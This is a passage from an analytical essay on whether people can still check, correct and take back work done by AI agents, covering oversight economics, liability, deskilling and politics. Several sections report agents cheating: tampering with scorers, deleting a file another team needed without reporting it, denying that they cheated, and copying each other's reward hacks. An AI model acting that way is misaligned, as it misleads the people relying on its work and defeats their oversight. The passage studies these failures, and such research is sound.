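where *L*<sub>a</sub> is the amount of work agents do and *τ*, between 0 and 1, is how closely they keep to what people intend. In this formula *s*<sub>v</sub> is a share of the agents' work only. If agents complete 1,000 tasks, people can check 60% of them and *τ* is 0.95, about 20 tasks look finished but have failed their purpose. One might be a program that passes all its tests and contains a security hole. Another might be a tutoring service that pleases students by giving them the answers.

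Work that fails unnoticed uses up money and electricity, and it counts as output until somebody discovers the failure. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Hollow Economy" for a future in which such work builds up. Agents trade, write software and file lawsuits in enormous volumes, so measured output soars, but people get less of what they wanted and direct very little of the activity. They may still own the companies and give the instructions, but they lack the feedback they need for control, because they can no longer tell from the figures they look at whether their goals have been met.

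Some of the theory's assumptions make this future look closer than it may be. Its production equation gives value only to work that people can check, but a correct tax return is just as useful if nobody checks it. In the example above, 380 of the 400 unchecked tasks would be fine, but the equation gives them no value.

Catalini and colleagues also assume that agents drift away from people's intentions as the gap widens. Alignment settles at

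*τ*\* = *T*<sub>nm</sub> / (*T*<sub>nm</sub> + *η*Δ*m*),

where *T*<sub>nm</sub> is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, and *η* is the strength of the drift. With *η* at 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight and at about 0.56 if they spend half. But an agent already in use doesn't become less loyal merely because nobody is looking. Drift is more plausible when developers train new agents on the unchecked work of old ones, and its speed is an assumption in the theory, with no measurement behind it.

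### When checking pays

Much of the unchecked work would be possible to check if someone paid for it. The figures here are only an illustration. Suppose a check costs $20 and catches any failure. An undetected failure costs society $500, of which the firm that used the agent bears $100 and its customers and other people bear the rest. Checking pays if

*qD* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the task has failed, *D* the cost of an undetected failure and *c* the cost of the check. For society, checking pays once failures exceed 20/500, or 4%. For the firm, it pays only above 20/100, or 20%.

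At any failure rate between 4% and 20%, a sensible firm skips checks that would benefit people overall. If 10% of 1,000 tasks fail, checking them all costs $20,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm. The firm doesn't check, because only $10,000 of that harm would have fallen on it. It would spend at most $10 on checking each task, although the harm to everyone would justify spending up to $50.

Making the firm liable for the harm closes the gap.

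| Share of the harm the firm pays | Firm's cost per failure | Firm checks once failures exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | 20% |
| 40% | $200 | 10% |
| 50% | $250 | 8% |
| 100% | $500 | 4% |

Holding firms liable works only if victims can prove what happened. If half of them can't, courts would have to award the other half $800 each to make the firm pay an average of $400 per victim. A firm with $1 million also can't pay $50 million in damages, however strict the law is.

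Liability wouldn't and shouldn't lead the firm to check everything, because society saves money by accepting the failures when fewer than 4% of tasks fail. If a check cost $60 and 10% of tasks failed, checking would cost more than the harm it prevented, and the firm would have to decide whether to use the agent at all. Some tasks can't be checked on any budget, because the result takes decades to appear or nobody understands it. Catalini and colleagues treat these as a separate blind spot, the only one where people literally cannot check.

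### How people supervise agents at present

The best records of supervision come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all such requests in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

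Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible and resembles how a manager treats a trusted employee. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction, and people don't always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. In 17% of cases, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

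Approving each action may be a weak check. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, users approve 93% of the agent's requests. If nearly all the requests were safe, a careful user would approve about as many as a user who never read them. Nobody can tell from the approval rate which users are careful unless someone plants errors to see who catches them.

People supervised agents less on harder tasks. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Catalini and colleagues would predict this pattern, since a long task has too many steps for anyone to approve one by one. Agents can partly make up for the reduced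 supervision by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a long task is more likely to include one. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to occur together. Someone also has to notice a reversible mistake before they can reverse it. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result by running it, so supervision could be much harder in law or medicine.

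A newer collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 public complaints about agents, including 622 about destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 17.1% of the incidents as significant and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well, so the collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It also covers only failures that users noticed, and unnoticed failures matter more to this argument.

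### Agents that cheat

Tests can reveal failures that users would miss. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this, so anyone who checked only the free space would have thought it had succeeded.

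The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these were the failure rates in the $20 example, nobody would need to check GPT-6.2 Astra, and even a selfish firm would check Grok 4.7. Checking the Gemini 4 models would benefit society, but the firm would skip it. Claude Opus 5.5 is right at 4%, the threshold above which checking benefits society, and its confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% is too wide to show which side of the threshold it is on.

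Real failure rates will differ, because the scenarios are designed to expose cheating and everyday work may offer fewer chances for it. Agents also make honest mistakes, which this test doesn't count. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Still, cheating rates vary so much between models that the choice of agent could matter more than the amount of checking. Some of the most capable models cheated least, which is evidence against the idea that agents must become less trustworthy as they improve. Even at a rate of 0.8%, agents would cheat on 8,000 of every million such tasks.

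Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same tests, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't expose every case either. The institute's staff check the runs by hand before publishing capability results, which is feasible for a few thousand runs but not for a few million.

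### The flash crash and trading halts

For decades, stock markets have let programs act faster than people can check, so they offer some evidence on whether rules set in advance can replace human checks. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points, or 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Catalini and colleagues cite this "flash crash" as a small forerunner of the sudden failures they expect in a Hollow Economy.

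American regulators traced the crash partly to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs were rapidly trading contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding many real buyers. The selling program therefore sped up as the market weakened, and finished in about 20 minutes. It met its volume target but drove down the price the company received.

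The fall in futures prices ended when the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. Buyers returned and the price began to rise. No person could have studied the situation and acted in that time. In the share market, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, some for a penny a share. Exchange officials cancelled those trades afterwards, so people still made the slower decisions.

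Regulators then introduced halts for individual shares. Under the current rules, a large company's shares generally stop trading for five minutes if their price stays for 15 seconds at a limit, usually 5% above or below the recent average. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. But on 24 August 2015 the rules caused nearly 1,300 halts, and traders struggled to price funds because they couldn't see the prices of shares that the funds held. Regulators and exchanges later adjusted the rules, which required human judgement.

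A halt also responds only to what it measures. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades and lost the firm over $460 million in 45 minutes. The prices of most of the affected shares never moved far enough to trigger a halt. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

Rules can therefore replace human checking of each act only when a failure quickly shows up in a number, stopping the agent is nearly harmless, and people can fix the damage later. A spending limit on a shopping agent meets these fairly demanding conditions well. But a misleading letter to a tenant changes no number that could trigger a rule, and pausing an agent that monitors hospital patients could hurt them.

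### Checking a sample

Nobody tests every light bulb that leaves a factory, and people needn't check everything agents do either. The number of random checks it takes to find a problem depends on how common the problem is, and hardly at all on the amount of work. If 4% of tasks fail, the chance that *n* checks find at least one failure is

1 − 0.96<sup>*n*</sup>,

which reaches 95% at 74 checks. At $20 each they cost $1,480, whether the agent has done 10,000 tasks or 10 million.

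Checking a sample of agents' work is the best answer to the claim that checking must fall behind as agents multiply. Catalini and colleagues agree that firms will turn to sampling, but they see it as a retreat because the share of work that gets checked shrinks. That share matters less than whether people learn the failure rate in time to repair the agent or stop using it.

Checking a sample of an agent's tasks is a poor way to catch rare disasters. If one task in 100,000 fails catastrophically, a firm needs about 300,000 checks, costing $6 million, for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure. Checks also can't find a failure that won't show for ten years.

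A sample can also go out of date quickly, because agents copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a firm sampled its agents and found 2% cheating, the rate could be twenty times higher later that week, so the firm would have to keep sampling.

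### AI checkers

AI can also do the checking. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that lets a separate reviewer agent give final approval for certain actions. If this works, checking gets cheaper as computing does, and the measurability gap could close.

Catalini and colleagues think AI checkers would only appear to close the gap. A checker built like the agent may share its blind spots, and would then approve the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of tasks and an AI checker misses a fifth of failures at random. Undetected failures then make up 2% of tasks, and a second such checker cuts this to 0.4%. If half of the failures instead come from a blind spot that the agent and both checkers share, the first checker leaves 6% of tasks as undetected failures and the second still leaves 5.2%, so adding more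 copies barely helps.

Catalini and colleagues assume that this effect is large, and some evidence supports them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies built them. Using a rival company's model as the checker may therefore help less than it seems.

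Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The rejected work stayed where other agents could see and copy it. A firm could reduce this risk by hiding rejected work from its other agents.

An imperfect checker can still be worth having. If an AI check costs 50 cents and catches 40% of failures, as in the blind-spot example, it is worth its cost to society when more than 0.25% of tasks fail, and to the firm when more than 1.25% do. But the firm may then drop its human checks. If 6% of tasks still fail undetected, a $20 human check would be worthwhile for society, though a firm that bears only $100 of the harm from each failure wouldn't pay for it.

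Checks on an agent work better when they use evidence that doesn't come from the agent. A bank balance shows whether a refund arrived, whatever the agent reports. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead builds test tasks with loopholes that automatically record when an agent uses them. This works in tests because the designer knows the loopholes in advance, but a firm often doesn't know them in ordinary work.

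### Insurance

Catalini and colleagues expect successful companies to sell agents' work together with a promise to pay if it fails, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". An insurer that covered the full $500 of harm at a 10% failure rate would have to charge at least $50 a task. The firm would pay for $20 checks to avoid that premium, and the insurer would have its own reasons to find out whether the checks worked.

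But a firm insures only against losses it would have to bear. Without full liability, it would insure only its own $100 loss, and a premium of about $10 would give it no reason to spend $20. Insurance can spread the cost of liability and help firms pay it, but it can't replace the law that makes firms liable.

Insurers also rely on failures being largely unrelated. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, an insurer can plan for about ten claims. If the firms all use the same agent and a single fault causes the failures, the insurer may receive no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

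To set a price, insurers need to know what goes wrong and how often, and companies publish little about it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Unmitigated?* that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk. This suggests that voluntary reporting won't supply the figures, though some of these companies may be managing risks they don't disclose. Compulsory reporting might also change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite evidence that when the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors.

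### Audit trails

A record of each action makes agents cheaper to check and liability cheaper to enforce. If a tamper-proof log cut the cost of a check from $20 to $5, checking would be worth the cost to society at failure rates above 1% and to the firm at rates above 5%, without any change in the law. Victims could also prove their claims more easily, so courts could give firms the same incentive with smaller awards.

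Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of the flash crash, partly because the records of orders were scattered across many exchanges and brokers. They then required the industry to build a single record of every order in American shares and options, which helps investigators reconstruct a crash but doesn't prevent one. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

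Somebody also has to read the log, as Knight's 97 emails show. A complete log of a million actions is too long for a person to read, and even a short log may leave out the important fact. The log of the landlord's agent would contain its letter about rival offers, with the time and a valid signature, but someone would have to try to contact the supposed rivals to learn that they didn't exist.

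## Reversibility: whether people could and would take the work back

Discovering that his AI agent invents rival offers helps the landlord only if he can dismiss it and deal with his tenants some other way. If he still knows the law and has his own records, he can take the task back. If he has forgotten how to let a flat and no human letting agent is left in town, he has given the task up, even though no contract stops him from taking it back.

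Whether people can take work back depends as much on how long they can wait as on their skill. A shopper can manage without new shoes for a month while she relearns how to compare prices, but a hospital can't leave patients undiagnosed while its doctors retrain. Somebody also has to want the work back. A bank might prefer not to pay its staff to answer the phones even though they could, while a government might want its own analysts but find that nobody had trained any.

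Gradual disempowerment could become permanent only if people became unable or unwilling to take tasks back from AI agents. If people could and did take tasks back whenever they disliked the results, institutions that had stopped following their wishes would soon follow them again.

### Skills that fade

The most direct evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it in only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations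 before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou also cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors with such tools found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without. Suppose a clinic's detection rate rose 8 points above its original level when the tool was on and fell 6 points below it when the tool was off. Its patients would benefit overall if the tool was on in more than 43% of examinations. A clinic can therefore do better with the tool even if its doctors lose some skill, but it would do worse than before if it ever had to work without the tool.

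The Polish study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed somewhat, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill among thirteen doctors in Norway. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured skill by how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

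| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues tested them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, doctors lose some skill while they are using AI and regain it after they stop, but the evidence for this is limited. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. A few hundred examinations with AI may also do less damage than ten years of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on physicians who use AI and concludes that it doesn't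 establish how large or lasting any harm from relying on AI is.

### Skills that people never form

A beginner who works with AI may never gain the skills that an experienced doctor could fall back on. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and the group with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards without being significantly faster. Those who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may have been the ones who preferred to ask for explanations. Anthropic, which published the trial, notes that people will need these skills to catch errors and oversee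 AI.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 55 students. Those with AI finished one task in about half the time, but straight after the session 48% could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without AI. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line at all, compared with 4% of the other group. Someone who can't remember any of her own program will have trouble repairing it, although remembering a line of code isn't the same as being able to program.

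Other studies find no clear harm, or even a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. In each session, the researchers randomly chose which of two computer labs could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled ten studies of programming students. When the exam allowed AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. When the exam banned AI, the difference was −0.06 (interval −0.36 to 0.24), which is consistent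 with anything from a moderate loss to a small gain.

How people use AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes read the students' chat logs and found that 61% of AI users had mainly used it to help them understand, while only 9% had it do the work for them. Those 9% wrote better essays with AI but had no advantage a week later. People whose agents complete whole tasks are in the same position as those 9%, so the students' average gain is weak evidence of how agents will affect people's skills.

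The design of the tool can also affect how well people work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice, then 17% worse than the others in an exam without it. Students with a version that gave hints instead of answers improved even more in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support claims in either direction about skills across a whole population, because the experiments are small and the large usage datasets don't record what people can do unaided.

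### Losing the posts where experts train

Most professionals learn on the job by doing simple work that an expert checks, and agents are good at much of that work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022. It describes a "skill pipeline problem" in which employers hire fewer beginners and those they hire get less practice. Contractor and Reyes cite a finding by Autor and colleagues that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

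A shortage of experts would appear late and take a long time to fix. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, each of whom trains for ten years and then works for 25. Forty retire each year and forty trainees replace them. If employers halve their intake of trainees today, the number of experts will stay at 1,000 for ten years and then fall by 20 a year. If employers notice the problem after 20 years, when 800 experts are left, and restore the old intake, the number will keep falling for another ten years, to 600.

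Employers may foresee a shortage of experts and still not act, because a firm that pays to train a beginner can lose her to a rival, so each firm would rather hire experts trained elsewhere. The shortage won't matter if agents do the experts' work reliably, but few experts will be left to check whether they do, a difficulty that Catalini, Hui and Wu also predict.

Written records don't fully solve the problem. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank, used in some of its nuclear warheads, but it had kept few records of how to make it, and nearly all the staff who knew had retired or left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the product didn't work properly. They found that the material depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which the old process had left in and the modern one removed. The original workers had never known the impurity mattered.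 The government recovered the skill after long delays and at great expense.

### Skills worth keeping

Many skills can disappear without anyone losing control. Engineers used slide rules until pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, and few can use one now. This left them no less in control, because rival companies make calculators, anyone can check one against another, and a patient engineer could relearn the slide rule from an old manual in a few days. But estimating the size of an answer was one part of the skill worth keeping. Engineers had to do it because a slide rule doesn't show where the decimal point goes, and the same kind of estimate lets people notice when they have typed the wrong number into a calculator.

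Airlines, by contrast, maintain their pilots' ability to fly by hand, though pilots rarely need it. Autopilots fly most of a typical flight, but they can disconnect without warning, as one did over the Atlantic in 2009 when ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The crew mishandled the aircraft and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and pilots also practise emergencies in simulators.

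People need to practise judgement as well as manual skills. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even those who seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. AI agents mainly take over this kind of thinking, so people may lose the ability to direct a task before the ability to carry it out.

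Airlines have unusually strong reasons to pay for practice, because a crash is public and ruinous and regulators can ground them. A company that hands its bookkeeping to an agent has no such pressure, but tests taken without AI can create some. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Among ordinary users, those whose records suggested heavier reliance on AI improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had reached elite competitions, which ban AI. People who used AI to practise rather than to avoid practising may have been more likely to reach those competitions, so the comparison doesn't prove that tests make people learn, although tests do show who can still do the work.

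### A tipping point in shared knowledge

People also learn from what others have worked out, and AI agents could leave them less to learn from. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), MIT researchers Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model how this could happen. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease behaves, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a hard case mainly helps her own patient, but she also adds a little to what all doctors know. If an accurate agent gives her the answer, she makes less effort, and the profession loses that contribution. She has little reason to consider that loss, because nearly all of it falls on other people.

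Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to one equation:

*G*′ = (1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*,

where *G* is the stock of general knowledge now, on a scale from 0 to 1, *G*′ is the stock in the next period, *δ* is the share that goes out of date, *e* is people's average effort and *λ* is how much that effort adds.

A simplified example shows where the tipping point comes from. Suppose a tenth of general knowledge, *G*, goes out of date each period and full effort at learning adds 0.1, just enough to keep *G* at 1. General knowledge makes learning more worthwhile and accurate AI makes it less so, so assume people make a full effort if *G*(1 − *a*) is above 0.2, where *a* is the AI's accuracy from 0 to 1, and no effort otherwise.

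| Accuracy of AI (*a*) | Knowledge needed for people to keep learning |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.2 |
| 0.5 | above 0.4 |
| 0.7 | above 0.67 |
| 0.9 | above 2, which is impossible |

At an AI accuracy of 0.5, a society that starts with plenty of knowledge keeps it, while one that starts below 0.4 loses it all. At 0.9, every society stops learning. Whether people can reverse this depends on when they abandon the AI. If they do so after 12 periods, they still have 0.28 of their knowledge, which is enough for learning to restart. If they wait for 16 periods, they have 0.19, and learning doesn't restart.

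In the full model, people's welfare rises with the accuracy of AI up to a point and then falls, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider limiting accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy of suspending agentic AI until knowledge recovers and then permanently capping the AI's accuracy. That would mean giving patients worse advice than doctors could give them, on the basis of a theory. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that pooling and sharing people's knowledge more effectively always improves welfare, which seems a much better first step.

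The collapse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model depends on people sharply reducing their effort when AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how sharply they do. Professions with compulsory training would lose less knowledge. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems and add more to shared knowledge. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, although older people pass on much of what a community knows. AI itself can also add to general knowledge, as it has by helping scientists design proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of the model, in which knowledge still shrinks but doesn't vanish.

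The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The drop shows that programmers shared less on the site. It is weaker evidence that they knew less, because they may have kept solving hard problems and discussed them somewhere less visible.

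### From delegation to weakened institutions

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar argument to governments. In Sahoo's account, AI systems direct attention and money to whatever is most conspicuous, so officials move from one crisis to the next. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, and institutions bypass it. Each time they do, the people who could have questioned the AI's recommendation get less practice, money and standing. Fewer of them object, so delegating more seems reasonable. People still vote and sign the budgets, but eventually they don't know enough to change what is in them.

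Sahoo represents people's capacity to question decisions as

*C*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *C*<sub>*t*</sub>(1 − *δD*<sub>*t*</sub> − *αU*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *D* is the share of decisions delegated and *U* is 1 if the remaining capacity goes unused and 0 if it doesn't. He sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09 a year. An institution that delegates everything then loses 17% of its capacity each year and half of it in under four years. One that delegates half of its decisions and keeps its staff in practice loses 4% a year and takes 17 years to lose half. In his simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with ordinary safeguards such as a formal right to contest decisions.

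These dates aren't forecasts. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall or stay level. This builds in much of the irreversibility that the model is meant to explain. The rates are also poorly supported, in part because one of Sahoo's sources for the decay of skills is a psychology paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

Real institutions sometimes rebuild skills they have given up. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once they had GPS, but brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy could jam or attack the satellites. This was fairly easy because other people, including instructors at the Merchant Marine Academy, had kept the skill. Sahoo's proposals would also preserve skills, by protecting budgets for long-term work from being diverted to a crisis and by requiring people to deliberate over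 some decisions themselves, even when that is slower.

### Whether people would resist

People who could take work back might not try. Scenarios of gradual loss mostly assume that they won't, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that this makes the scenarios implausible. Jedlička writes that feedback in the work of Kulveit and colleagues only reinforces the danger, as job losses weaken politics and weak politics leads to more job losses. He sees little in it about people noticing what is happening, organising and fighting back. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

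Jedlička thinks people may react before the technology arrives. If enough of them expect AI to take over, their strikes, laws or riots could redirect its development and make the prediction false. He calls such a break a "social singularity". This is a good objection to any forecast that assumes the public won't react, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They consider governments stepping in to correct the economy, but expect the attempt to fail as AI weakens governments too.

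His historical examples are mixed. When the Luddites, English textile workers, began smashing machines in 1811, the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The machines spread despite the Luddites' resistance. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 had more success. The historians Hobsbawm and Rudé judged their movement the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because many farmers didn't bring the machines back on the old scale.

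Jedlička's more recent example, the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, supports both sides of the argument. After 148 days, the writers won limits on how studios could use AI, including a rule that no studio can force a writer to use it. People evidently do organise against displacement, and skilled professionals can do it well. But the strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear.

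### Opinion and legislation in 2026

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Yet people who dislike the pace also keep using the products. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September. People can consistently do both, because one person who stops using AI gives up its benefits without slowing its development. They may therefore want a law that binds everyone.

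There is no such law yet. On 4 December 2026 the news site Transformer described three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and pause advanced development. Congress has passed none of the four.

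Bills often take years to pass, and the existence of these is evidence of the mobilisation Jedlička describes. But they mainly concern how powerful or dangerous AI may become, so they are much stronger evidence of a will to slow AI down than of a will to take work back. A pause would slow further displacement without returning any task to a person, and limits on dangerous models wouldn't require a hospital or a ministry to keep staff who can work without AI.

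### Firms that took work back

Companies have reversed themselves faster than legislatures have acted. Klarna resumed hiring after its AI assistant handled unusual customer queries badly. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot was reducing calls. The staff's union said calls were rising and took the dispute to the workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed, and let the staff keep their jobs.

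Other reversals may be harder than these two. Customers noticed the bad service immediately, many people can still answer a phone, and the Australian staff hadn't yet left. Both companies also changed course because the AI wasn't good enough, so we can't infer from them whether a company would take work back from a cheap, capable agent to keep people in control. Competition gives companies good reason to keep using such an agent.

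### Money and influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not take work back from AI if companies won't, because economic power also shapes politics and opinion. As more wealth comes from AI, the owners of AI can spend more on persuading the public and its representatives. Sahoo likewise stresses that people with economic power pay for campaigns and control media platforms.

This has started in the United States, where AI investors and a co-founder of OpenAI launched a campaign group called Leading the Future in August 2025, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. Because money from AI pays for both sides, one view is less likely to silence the other, but AI companies also fund much of the argument about how to control them.

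The October poll shows that the money hasn't bought public approval, which counts against the strongest version of the reply, that wealth produces the opinions the wealthy need. But they may not need public approval, because things stay as they are if Congress does nothing. Opponents of regulation only have to delay it, while supporters have to win a majority and then enforce the result.

Jedlička concedes that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, that authorities might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. The evidence up to December 2026 fits this cautious version of his view. People have noticed and objected, and in a few workplaces they have won, but those wins came where the employer still needed them or the machine did the job badly. Nobody has yet had to take back a task that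 agents do well, that few people can still do, and that makes money for the agents' owners.

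## Measurements that would tell delegation from loss of control

The share of a company's code written by AI doesn't measure how much control its programmers have. If AI writes all of the code, the figure is 100% whether the programmers have more control than before or less. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, identifies this problem in many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment. Counts of bot traffic have the same problem.

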